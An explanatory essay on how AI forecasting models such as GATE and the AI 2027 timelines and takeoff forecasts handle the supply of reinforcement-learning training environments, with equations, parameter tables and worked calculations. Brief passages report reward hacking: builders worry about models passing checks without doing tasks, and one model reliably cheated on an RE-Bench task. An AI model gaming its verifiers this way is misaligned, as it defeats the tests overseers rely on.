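# How AI timeline and takeoff models treat the building of training environments

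## Training environments and the inputs that forecasting models count

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model it had trained this way on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. AI companies have since used the method to teach models to repair software, search the web and operate office programs. For each skill, someone has to build a *training environment*, which consists of a task, a real or simulated software setting in which to attempt it, and a way of scoring the attempt.

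Several research groups publish quantitative forecasts of when AI will match people at AI research and how fast it will improve after that. If progress now depends partly on training environments, every such forecast assumes something about their supply, even if its builders never stated the assumption. Identifying it requires knowing what an environment consists of and which inputs the standard equations include.

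### One environment, from repository to reward

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned 2,438 bug reports from 11 popular open-source Python projects into environments. On average, the AI model receives a repository of about 970 code files and 340,000 lines, plus a description of the problem in about 240 words. The human programmer's fix edited about 70 lines. The model's fix is judged by tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. About ten of them fail before the repair and should pass after it, and several hundred more check that the repair broke nothing else.

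*SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, defines a task as a repository, a saved version of it, a problem statement and a set of tests. The model submits a patch and receives a reward of 1 if every required test passes, and 0 otherwise. The part of an environment that scores the model's work is its *verifier*. Here the verifier is the set of tests. If the task were to write a report, the verifier might be a grading rubric that a second language model applies.

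*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how an Amazon team trained a mid-sized open model, describes how a model learns from such a task. Each task is a folder with an instruction file, a recipe for setting up the software, and a test script. The model issues tens to hundreds of commands in one attempt. The environment copies the tests in only at the end, so the model cannot read them beforehand. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The successes are then 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successes. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

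### The work of building

Pan and colleagues searched for well-used Python projects, found 358, and used a script to extract 64,689 raw tasks from them. Each raw task had code, a problem description and a known solution, but no working installation and no guarantee that its tests could distinguish a good fix from a bad one. For 11 of the projects, the team then sorted the tasks by software version, read configuration files and documentation to work out which other packages each old version needed, and installed those packages. They kept only the tasks for which the human fix passed more tests than the unrepaired code did.

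The setup and checking took about 10,000 hours of processor time and 200 hours of human work, or roughly five minutes of human work per surviving task. This understates the labor the tasks required, because open-source developers had already written the bug reports, fixes and tests.

Where no such archive exists, builders have to invent both the task and the verifier. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. The top concern was *reward hacking*, where a model earns the score without doing the task. For instance, it might find the real fix in a later saved version of a code repository. Preventing this takes many rounds of checking. Builders also have to set the difficulty so that the current model sometimes succeeds, and several interviewees gave a minimum success rate of 2 or 3%. Builders must also supervise the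 contractors who write the tasks, which mostly cost from $200 to $2,000 per task.

*Environment-building labor* means all of this designing, coding, checking and repairing, whether people or software do it. Software already does some of it. *GLM-5* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes a pipeline that analyzes a repository's dependencies, builds the working installation and generates the test commands. A language model then writes the code that reads the test results.

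### Labor, stock and compute

"Scaling up environments" can mean hiring more builders, owning more environments, or spending more compute on training in them. A project can be short of one of these without being short of the others. Pan and colleagues had 2,438 environments, but their computing budget let them collect only 491 successful attempts to train on, and performance was still rising at that point. Chang and colleagues trained their coding agent on about 4,000 tasks and left some 10,000 more unused, also because they lacked compute. Barber and Denain, writing about the leading labs, call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck. These findings are compatible, because a lab with a thousand times the compute of an academic team can use up a stock of environments that the academic team would never exhaust.

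"Environment" may mean one container with one task, or a simulated website that supports hundreds of tasks. Here, the stock means the number of distinct tasks, each with its setting and verifier. How much of that stock is useful depends on which model is training. When Chang and colleagues screened questions for a web-search agent, their model never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half offered no learning signal. A stronger model would learn from some of the questions this one never solved, but it would always solve more of the rest. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from an AI safety organization, notes that companies can reuse environments across training runs but that environments may eventually grow obsolete. Some building therefore only replaces environments that are no longer useful.

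Environments are also not interchangeable. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides training data, including environments, into quantity (more of the same), quality (the same skills at a higher level) and coverage (skills the existing data does not show). Another ten thousand Python bug reports would add quantity, but they would do little for a lab that lacks environments for training models to choose good experiments.

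### What the forecasts calculate

A *timeline model* predicts when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as being able to do all of an AI company's coding. A *takeoff model* predicts how fast AI will improve once it does much of the AI research itself. Some forecasts do both with one set of equations.

Most of these models are based on *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a company triples its computing power and doubles its software's efficiency, effective compute rises sixfold. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early forecasters compared computers with the raw processing power of the brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and counted better algorithms as extra computation. In later models, including Epoch AI's GATE, AI takes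 over part of the research.

Environments are hard to see in the software half of the product. *Software progress*, often called "algorithmic progress," means gains in ability that do not come from more computing power. Analysts usually measure it by how much less training compute a given ability requires each year. A newsletter post from Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The same post argues that better data, which it says includes reinforcement learning environments, may account for most of this progress, though its author is not sure the numbers add up. If that is even half right, a curve labelled "algorithms" already includes a good deal of environment building.

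The other common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a group that tests AI systems, pays professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an AI's success rate against those durations and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person; the AI may finish it in minutes. METR marks values above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it was using in May 2026. Its tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, much like training environments, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work.

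### The research equation

To say how fast software improves, forecasters borrow an equation from the economics of growth, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency *S*. On the right, *R* is research effort and *θ* sets the scale. The exponent *λ* is normally at or below 1. A value below 1 means that twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate work and wait for one another. The exponent *β* describes how past progress affects later progress. A positive *β* means that researchers have already made the easy improvements, so later ones are harder, while a negative *β* would mean that old discoveries make new ones easier.

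If both exponents are 0.5, for example, doubling the research effort raises the growth rate by 41%. Once software is four times as efficient as it was at the start, the same effort produces half the original growth rate. Effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, puts *β* between 0.3 and 1.

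AI contributes by raising research effort, *R*. If AI help quadruples *R*, growth in this example doubles. That factor of two is the *AI research speed-up*, which is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it. Other writers call it uplift or the progress multiplier. If *R* eventually rises in proportion to *S*, because better AI means more and better researchers, the growth rate is proportional to *S* to the power *λ* − *β*. Progress then accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows if it is smaller.

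The model has no variable for data. A good environment raises *S*, since the same compute produces more ability. *R* might include the people who built the environment, or it might leave them out because they are contractors.

### Substitutes and complements

Research effort itself has ingredients, chiefly labor and the computing power for experiments, and a forecast needs a rule for combining them. The usual one is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

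$$Y=\left[\alpha X_1^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)X_2^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*Y* is output, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the inputs, and *α* is the weight on the first. The parameter *ρ*, which can be at most 1, determines how well one input can replace the other. Above zero the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. Below zero they are complements, and the scarce one holds output down. At zero the formula becomes a product of powers, known as Cobb-Douglas. In the table both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, giving an output of 1, and then only the first grows.

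| *ρ* | *X*₁ = 10 | *X*₁ = 100 | *X*₁ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | no ceiling |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| −1 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −2 (stronger complements) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| −∞ (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*X*₁ can represent training compute and *X*₂ the stock of environments. If the two are substitutes, a lab short of environments can compensate by running more attempts at the tasks it has. With *ρ* at −1, a hundredfold increase in compute does not quite double the result if the stock of environments stays the same. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the same problem with compute as the fixed input, and ranks it among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could speed up its own improvement without new hardware.

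Small departures of *ρ* from zero matter less than one might expect. Kwa reports that the AI Futures Model sets *ρ* near −0.15 for labor and compute. His own note uses Cobb-Douglas (*ρ* = 0) because the ratio of the two inputs shifts only ten- to a hundredfold over the period. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in one input alone multiplies output by 2.9 at *ρ* = −0.15 and by 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas, which supports his choice. For a hundredfold increase, the figures are 6.8 and 10, a bigger gap than he suggests. None of this establishes the right *ρ* for environments and compute, which are a different pair of inputs.

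Fixed proportions also apply between tasks, where the result is called Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of research work and does it fast enough never to delay the rest, people can move to the remaining tasks, and the output of labor rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), or fivefold at *f* = 0.8. If building environments is part of the remaining fifth and people still do it, the output of labor can rise at most fivefold, however good AI becomes at everything else.

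### Omitted, absorbed and explicit inputs

A forecast can handle the supply of training environments in three ways, one of which is to omit it. *GATE* (2025) acknowledges that its account of AI development leaves out the availability and quality of data. Epoch AI's guide to the model tells users to interpret its results on the assumption that only physical computation and better algorithms improve AI.

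An *absorbed* input has no variable of its own but changes along with something that does. The AI Futures Project writes that its model "implicitly assumes" that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. Redwood Research makes a similar argument without equations. It says that better environments drove part of the recent trend, so extending the trend already assumes that environments will keep improving.

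An *explicit* input has its own variable, so it can run short while everything else grows. To treat environments this way, a model would need a stock of environments, the rates at which they are built and wear out, and a rule, such as the CES formula, that relates the stock to compute.

Omission and absorption can be hard to tell apart, because a modeller may leave data out of the equations but still set the speed of software progress from historical figures that better data helped to produce. In most cases, a reader can distinguish them by asking four questions.

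1. **Is environment supply a variable?** A mention in the accompanying text does not count. There has to be a quantity that a user could cut in half, with some effect on the predicted date.

2. **If not, which variable absorbs it?** Software efficiency is the usual candidate, followed by research effort and the time-horizon trend. Whichever it is, the forecast then carries a hidden promise that environments will keep pace with that variable.

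3. **Does AI labor raise it?** If AI can build environments, better AI produces more of them, and these produce better AI. Redwood Research thinks such a loop could make progress faster than exponential, though it expects a gradual effect. A forecast may include the loop by accident, when AI speeds up "software progress" as a whole and environments ride along inside it.

4. **Which adjustable parameter could stand in for scarcity?** A reader who expects a shortage can raise *β*, lower *ρ*, or reduce the share of research that AI is able to automate. In Kwa's model the median date for automating 99% of AI research is mid-2032, and fixing *β* at 0.9, near the top of his range, moves it to 2034. The substitution is rough. A higher *β* makes every further gain in software a little harder, whereas a shortage of environments might bite suddenly in one field and ease once AI learns to build for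 it.

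## GATE: automation driven by compute, with no term for data

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. It represents the world economy as a loop in which spending on AI leads to automation, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. Anyone can change the settings in an online playground and see how the results change. Epoch built the model to study economic growth, but it also produces dates for automation, because the share of human work that AI can do rises over the simulated years until it reaches 100%.

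GATE's closest predecessor is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023). According to the AI Futures Project, both models estimate the training compute for human-level AI with Ajeya Cotra's method, then add the effect of AI on its own development. Davidson also introduced the idea of a gap between the compute at which AI starts to matter economically and the compute at which it can do everything. GATE uses that gap to set the pace of automation.

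### From investment to automated work

An imaginary *social planner* makes all the decisions in GATE. Economists use this device to avoid modelling competing firms and governments. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital (such as buildings and machines), AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner picks the division that gives people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, and by default knows in advance how automation will unfold.

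In GATE, a dollar's worth of chips performs about 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) a year at the start of 2025. Costs rise steeply if the planner expands the chip stock quickly, and 30% of the stock wears out every year. Hardware research increases the computing power that a dollar of new chips provides, while software research makes every chip more useful, including those already installed.

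The planner then splits the resulting effective compute between training AI and running it. Training compute accumulates in a single training run, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The size of that run determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" there are to do them. These workers produce goods and services alongside people. GATE treats tasks as complements, with *ρ* = −0.65 in the CES formula, so tasks that still need people hold back total output. Output still rises, and the planner reinvests some of it, which starts the loop again.

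For dates, the decisive step is the one from training compute to tasks. In *GATE* it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$f(C)=f_0+(1-f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10}C-(\log_{10}T-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

Here *f* is the share of labor tasks that AI can do, *C* is effective training compute, and *f*₀ is the starting share, which the team sets at 10%. The two main parameters are *T* and *Δ*. *T* is the compute needed for full automation. The team took its default of 10 to the power 36.5, or about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, from Cotra's report, and the playground accepts values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. *Δ* is the "FLOP gap," the number of powers of ten between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete. *f* stays at 10% below that range and at 100% above it.

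Users set the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run in 2025 and *T*. That distance is 10.8 powers of ten and the default fraction is 55%, so the gap is about 5.9 powers of ten. Automation therefore starts to rise at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute after that adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. At 10³³ FLOP, that share is 47%.

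Part of *C* can come from letting AI compute for longer while it works. GATE allows this computation to increase by up to five orders of magnitude and treats the full increase as equivalent to 2.5 orders of magnitude more training compute. Full automation then requires a training run of only 10³⁴ FLOP, although the hardest tasks take a very large amount of computation to run.

With default settings, GATE's planner immediately puts about a quarter of world output into AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025 and economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The planner invests this much because the world pays roughly $50 trillion a year for labor, and AI would capture much of that under full automation.

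The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) tried the playground for their podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put full automation at roughly 2035 or 2040 under the default settings, and somewhere in the second half of the century with *T* at its maximum. The launch post for *GATE* gives a looser figure, enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and advises against treating any output as a precise prediction. That advice seems right, because the model's planner spends far more on AI than anyone does. Differences between runs are more informative than the dates.

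### The software equation

Software efficiency *S* follows the research equation from growth economics, with *φ* in place of *β*:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta_S\,S^{-\phi_S}\,I_S^{\lambda_S}$$

The input *I* is the number of dollars that the planner spends on software research in a year. A further factor, left out here, slows growth to zero as *S* approaches a ceiling. Epoch AI lists these defaults in the model's documentation:

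| Parameter | Default |
|---|---|
| Software growth at the start | 70% a year |
| Software research spending at the start | $5 billion a year |
| Returns to research spending, *λ* | 0.14 |
| Ratio *λ*/*φ* | 1.25 |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level |

The exponent of 0.14 is the product of two estimates, 0.4 for the returns to research labor and 0.35 for a price correction. The team based the first loosely on data from the chess program Stockfish. The second accounts for higher wages and other costs, which absorb some of any increase in spending. A budget ten times as large therefore buys about 2.2 times as much research, which raises software growth by 38%.

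The documentation's ratio implies a *φ* of about 0.11, but the paper's appendix lists 0.32 because the team used 0.4 instead of 0.14 as the numerator when dividing by 1.25. A tenfold gain in software efficiency cuts the growth rate by 23% with the lower value and by 52% with the higher one. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the paper alone will get much slower software progress in later years.

### Where environments would have to enter

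GATE has no parameter for the supply of training environments, so a user cannot test the effect of halving it. The model's planner can buy chips and research, but not data.

Software efficiency, *S*, is the part of GATE that comes closest to covering training environments. Epoch AI's documentation describes software research as developing better algorithms and "using higher quality data," so a good set of environments would count as a gain in *S*. However, the team based its figure of 70% a year on studies by Hernandez and Brown (2020), Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), and Ho and colleagues (2024), which measured progress in image classifiers and language models and all predate o1. The team also chose a slower rate than most of these studies found, reasoning that progress toward automating every task is slower than progress on a narrow benchmark.

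Leaving out environments could bias GATE's dates in either direction. If environments become scarce, the dates are too early. If environments have sped up software progress since 2024, a growth rate from before then is too low, and the dates are too late. The Epoch AI newsletter's best guess is that software progress, including gains from better data, is now tenfold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in GATE.

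Environments also matter to the automation function, in which a given amount of effective compute always automates the same share of tasks, whatever the model trained on. *GATE* defends this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's performance from its number of parameters and number of training examples. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of those two numbers, but compute can represent both only if developers can find more examples whenever they have more compute. For years they could, because the web held plenty of unused text. GATE extends the relationship by more than ten orders of magnitude and to every kind of paid work, including jobs for which nobody has written a task or a verifier.

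Fradkin raised a similar doubt on the podcast. He accepted that the compute in GATE's range would be enough for full automation, but asked whether having the compute guarantees the ability, and how long it would take to get from one to the other. When Benzell asked if he meant the data pipeline, Fradkin replied that he meant more than that, including finding the right algorithm.

AI labor does not build environments in the model either. The software equation in *GATE* has no research tasks, although the AI Futures Project describes both GATE and Davidson's model as dividing AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. The equation uses total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labor separately. Digital workers produce the economy's output, and a share of that output funds research.

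Automated labor can therefore help only by increasing the research budget. If AI doubles world output and the planner keeps the same share of it for software research, spending doubles and software growth rises by 10%. If environments count as part of *S*, this is how AI would lead to more of them. The effect is weak mainly because of the price correction, which makes sense if research depends on scarce people whose wages rise with demand. If AI could do the work at a constant price, *λ* would be 0.4, and a tenfold budget would raise software growth 2.5-fold instead of 1.4-fold. A user who expects AI to build environments cheaply can best approximate that view by raising *λ*.

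Even then, the gains have to pass through the wider economy. Potlogea and Ho say that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, is not possible in GATE. Software efficiency could rise by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. GATE, then, includes neither a shortage of environments nor AI that builds them.

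### The missing data term

*GATE* acknowledges the omission under the heading "Failure to incorporate data production." It argues that scarce or poor data could hold back AI even when compute is abundant, so the model may automate tasks too early. As evidence, it cites a 2022 projection by Villalobos and colleagues that developers would exhaust the public stock of training data. It adds that the problem is likely to be worst for complex tasks that involve physical action or experiments, where data is costly to gather.

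The passage discusses data in general, not reinforcement learning environments, but its argument also applies to them. A verifier for laboratory work is expensive for the same reason that laboratory data is. Some of GATE's authors later founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments.

As a remedy, the team proposes adding data as a complement to compute. In the automation function, *C* would become a CES combination of compute and data with *ρ* below zero. The team lists this among four directions for future work and places the data constraint in the period before AI reaches human-level performance. That timing would fit a shortage that ends once AI can produce the data itself, although the team does not give this reason.

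GATE gives chips a stock, a flow of new investment, a cost that rises when the flow speeds up, and a rate of wear. Environments could be added with the same four features, of which the rising cost matters most. If the planner spent 1% of that first year's $25 trillion on tasks at $2,000 each, near the top of the usual price range that Barber and Denain report, it could order 125 million of them. At a fixed price, the planner could therefore buy enough to end any shortage within a year. A shortage can last only if the price climbs as builders run out of qualified people, and nobody has estimated how fast it would climb.

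Epoch AI does not appear to have added a data term to GATE since. The model's documentation had no data parameter as of November 2026. In an annual review, Epoch AI (2026) described further work on GATE as calibrating it with real-world data and adjusting its equations and parameters, and did not mention a data input. It also proposed a three-month study of whether scarce training data, including reinforcement learning environments, would limit AI progress, but the study still needed a funder. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its newest publications, shows no GATE release between November 4 and December 3, 2026.

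### Raising the compute requirement instead

A user who expects a shortage of good training tasks can still approximate it by raising *T*, because if models learn less from each unit of training compute, full automation takes more compute. If effective training compute starts at *C*₀ and grows *g*-fold a year, it reaches *T* after log₁₀(*T*/*C*₀)/log₁₀(*g*) years. Making *T* ten times larger adds 1 to the numerator, which delays full automation by 1/log₁₀(*g*) years.

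The published material does not give GATE's compute path year by year, but there are two ways to estimate *g* roughly. One uses the trends the team used to set its defaults, in which training compute grows by five powers of ten a decade and software efficiency by 70% a year. The other works backward from the dates Benzell and Fradkin read off, which require the training run to grow from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10³⁴ FLOP, or 8.3 powers of ten, in the 10 or 15 years after the start of 2025.

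| Basis for the growth rate | *g* | Delay if *T* is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trend alone | 3.2 | 2.0 years |
| Compute trend and software growth | 5.4 | 1.4 years |
| Default run, full automation in 2035 | 6.8 | 1.2 years |
| Default run, full automation in 2040 | 3.6 | 1.8 years |

The methods agree fairly well. On the combined trend, the training run would reach 10³⁴ FLOP in 2036, which is within the range from the playground. A tenfold higher requirement would add between one and two years. In a milder shortage, where poor environments made all training half as effective, *T* would double and the delay would be roughly four to seven months at these growth rates.

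These delays are probably too short, because growth in GATE slows down. At a constant 1.2 to 1.8 years per power of ten, raising *T* to its maximum, 4.5 powers of ten above the default, would push full automation back to between 2040 and 2048. According to Benzell and Fradkin, it slips to the second half of the century, a delay of at least 10 to 15 years, or 2.2 to 3.3 years per power of ten. Growth slows because the planner's huge initial increase in spending can happen only once, and because software and hardware efficiency both approach their ceilings. The correct *g* is therefore the growth rate after the original date of full automation, which is lower than the average up to that date.

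Raising *T* tenfold delays partial automation, such as AI being able to do a third of all work, less than it delays full automation. Because the playground sets the FLOP gap as a fraction of a distance, the compute needed for automation to start rises by only 0.45 orders of magnitude.

Raising *T* is an imperfect stand-in for a shortage of environments, whatever value one picks. In GATE, a planner can always offset a higher *T* with more compute. More compute might not make up for a real shortage of environments, since a model that always passes its existing tasks learns nothing from attempting them again. *T* is also constant, so the extra requirement remains even if AI learns to build the missing environments halfway through the simulation. Finally, a higher *T* increases the compute needed for every task AI has yet to automate. GATE arranges tasks on a single scale from easy to hard and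 does not specify which jobs lie where, so it cannot represent a world with plenty of environments for programming and very few for managing a construction site.

A lasting shortage in particular fields is more like a cap on *f*. The playground also lets users set such a cap, for example by limiting automation to 80% of tasks. With *ρ* at −0.65, this cap still allows large gains. Unlimited AI labor on 80% of tasks would raise the economy's combined labor input about 12-fold if people stayed in their present tasks, and about 60-fold if everyone moved to the remaining 20%. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, the 60-fold increase would be only fivefold.

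This result applies to the economy as a whole. The speed of AI progress depends more on whether the missing fifth includes the skills of AI researchers, such as choosing experiments and interpreting their results. GATE cannot capture this because it models software research as spending, with no tasks that AI could learn or fail to learn.

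## AI 2027: what the story says and what the calculation contains

Training environments have a much larger role in the text of AI 2027 than in GATE. The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, together with several research supplements. Two supplements calculate dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when AI will automate coding, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) predicts how soon superintelligence will follow. In the story, OpenBrain spends billions on training data and later has AI build its environments. Neither forecast has a variable for environment building, although it appears in the reasoning behind one of the numbers.

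### Data and environments at OpenBrain

In January 2027 OpenBrain is training a model called Agent-2, partly on synthetic data, which AI generates and the company filters for quality. A footnote mentions rejection sampling, in which a model answers a question many times and developers train it only on the answers that pass a check. OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves working through long tasks. Another footnote puts the cost at $4 billion a year, for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. Agent-2 also trains almost continuously by reinforcement learning on an "ever-expanding suite of diverse difficult tasks," including video games, coding challenges and research tasks. AI 2027 does not specify who builds these tasks or what they cost.

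By March 2027, three datacenters full of Agent-2 copies generate training data day and night. The next model, Agent-3, is a *superhuman coder*. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI that does AI-research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Agent-3 is still weak at research taste, which is harder to train because feedback takes longer and there is less data. But with coding automated, OpenBrain can "quickly churn out high-quality training environments" for such skills. In earlier environments, a model received some processors and instructions for experiments, and the company graded its work as it would an engineer's. In the new ones, a thousand copies share a few hundred processors and a set of research challenges, and their score depends on how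 impressive their progress is.

Coding skill can produce most of such an environment, but not necessarily the verifier, because judging which research result is impressive takes research taste, which Agent-3 lacks. AI 2027 addresses this in a passage on iterated distillation and amplification, a technique in which a model uses extra computation to reach a better answer and is then trained to give that answer directly. The technique had worked mainly in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. By March 2027, the models grade subjective work well enough for the technique to help with many other tasks. Training for research taste depends on this improvement in grading, which the scenario covers in only one sentence.

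### Where the year 2027 came from

The dates did not come from these passages. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Eli Lifland recalls that 2027 was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to work through many steps while noticing and correcting mistakes. Companies had done little training for this skill, so a few more orders of magnitude might be enough.

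Such training requires long tasks, so Kokotajlo's original estimate depended more directly on the supply of environments than the published timelines forecast does. The estimate was an intuition, though, and included no figure for the number of tasks.

The team wrote the timelines and takeoff forecasts later. Lifland says moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the forecasts mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. The takeoff forecast did influence the spacing between milestones.

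The scenario also sketches a time-horizon path that reaches the right month. The horizon at 80% success starts at 30 minutes. The first doubling takes four months, each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of slightly more than a working year. Twelve doublings turn 30 minutes into 2,048 hours, and they take

$$4\times\frac{1-0.85^{12}}{0.15}\approx 23\ \text{months},$$

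which is the time from April 2025 to March 2027. Nothing in this sum represents the $4 billion of recordings or the three datacenters of synthetic data. Without them the story would be different, but the arithmetic would give the same date.

### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method, time-horizon extension, is a more careful version of this calculation. They start from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in March 2025, and estimate when the trend will reach the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. The table gives both forecasters' numbers where they differ. The ranges are 80% intervals, and a year of task length means 2,000 working hours.

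| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
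| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months | 4 months |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

Lifland believes a six-month horizon on real work would be enough. He raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks leave out some of the difficulties of real projects, and the people METR timed were less expert and less familiar with the code than a company's own staff.

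With the central values, Lifland's threshold is 16.3 doublings away and Jurkovic's is ten. The time needed depends heavily on what happens to the doubling time:

| Each doubling takes | Lifland's threshold | Jurkovic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 37 months (2028) | 29 months (2027) |
| The same time | 73 months (2031) | 45 months (2028) |
| 10% more time than the last | 168 months (2039) | 72 months (2031) |

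These dates don't account for the last two parameters or any help from AI. The full simulation speeds up progress as AI takes over more of the research, and it runs thousands of times with randomly drawn values. In April 2025, the median was 2027 for both forecasters.

None of the parameters is a quantity of data or environments. The assumption about their supply is mostly in the doubling time. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months. They note that companies had been scaling up agency training, which might explain the faster trend. If so, the 4.5-month estimate reflects a period when companies were rapidly adding tasks for agents to train on, and using it for later years assumes that they continue to do so. At a constant doubling time, choosing 4.5 months over seven brings the date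 forward by 25 months for Jurkovic's threshold and 41 months for Lifland's. Environments probably account for only part of that difference.

Longer tasks are also more expensive to supply, since a builder has to design and check a month of work instead of an hour. In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic consider whether each longer horizon will require a lot of training on tasks of that length. If so, the path on which doublings get slower would be more likely than the 10% chance it has in the forecast.

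Raising the required horizon would be a poor way to represent a shortage, because on the accelerating path no threshold can push the date past December 2028. The doubling times shrink from 4.5 months to 4.05, 3.65 and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total, after which the horizon is infinite.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland puts more weight on the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one of the other two because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, so even a professionally built verifier had failed. By extrapolating the trend in scores, they projected that AI would match the best human engineers on these tasks in 2026. They then estimated what would still separate such an AI from a superhuman coder. The table gives their median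 estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, alongside those of professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops: no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization in a company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
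| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, though sums of medians are only a rough guide when the distributions are this skewed. After adjusting for AI's help with research, the simulation gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

Environment supply does not have its own row. The feedback-loop gap comes closest, but it concerns whether AI can work from a vague description without tests, rather than whether developers can write enough tests to train it. Jurkovic's low estimate partly reflects the possibility that reinforcement learning on easily checked tasks will carry over to hard-to-check ones, which would also reduce the number of environments developers need for those tasks.

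FutureSearch estimates 11 months for engineering complexity, compared with three for Lifland and Jurkovic. One of its reasons for the higher figure is that training might require synthetic data, which would be very hard to generate for such large projects. FutureSearch also gives other reasons and does not say how many of the eight extra months come from this one.

The last row is an allowance for unknown problems, and a shortage of environments could be one of them. Lifland's 80% interval for it is one to 30 months, which could include a two-year delay, but the allowance also has to cover every other unknown problem. The simulation also converts all gaps from 2024 months into calendar months by dividing them by the speed of AI-assisted progress. This is reasonable if AI can fix the shortage. If the problem is too few human specialists to write and check tasks, faster AI research would not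 shorten the delay by the same factor.

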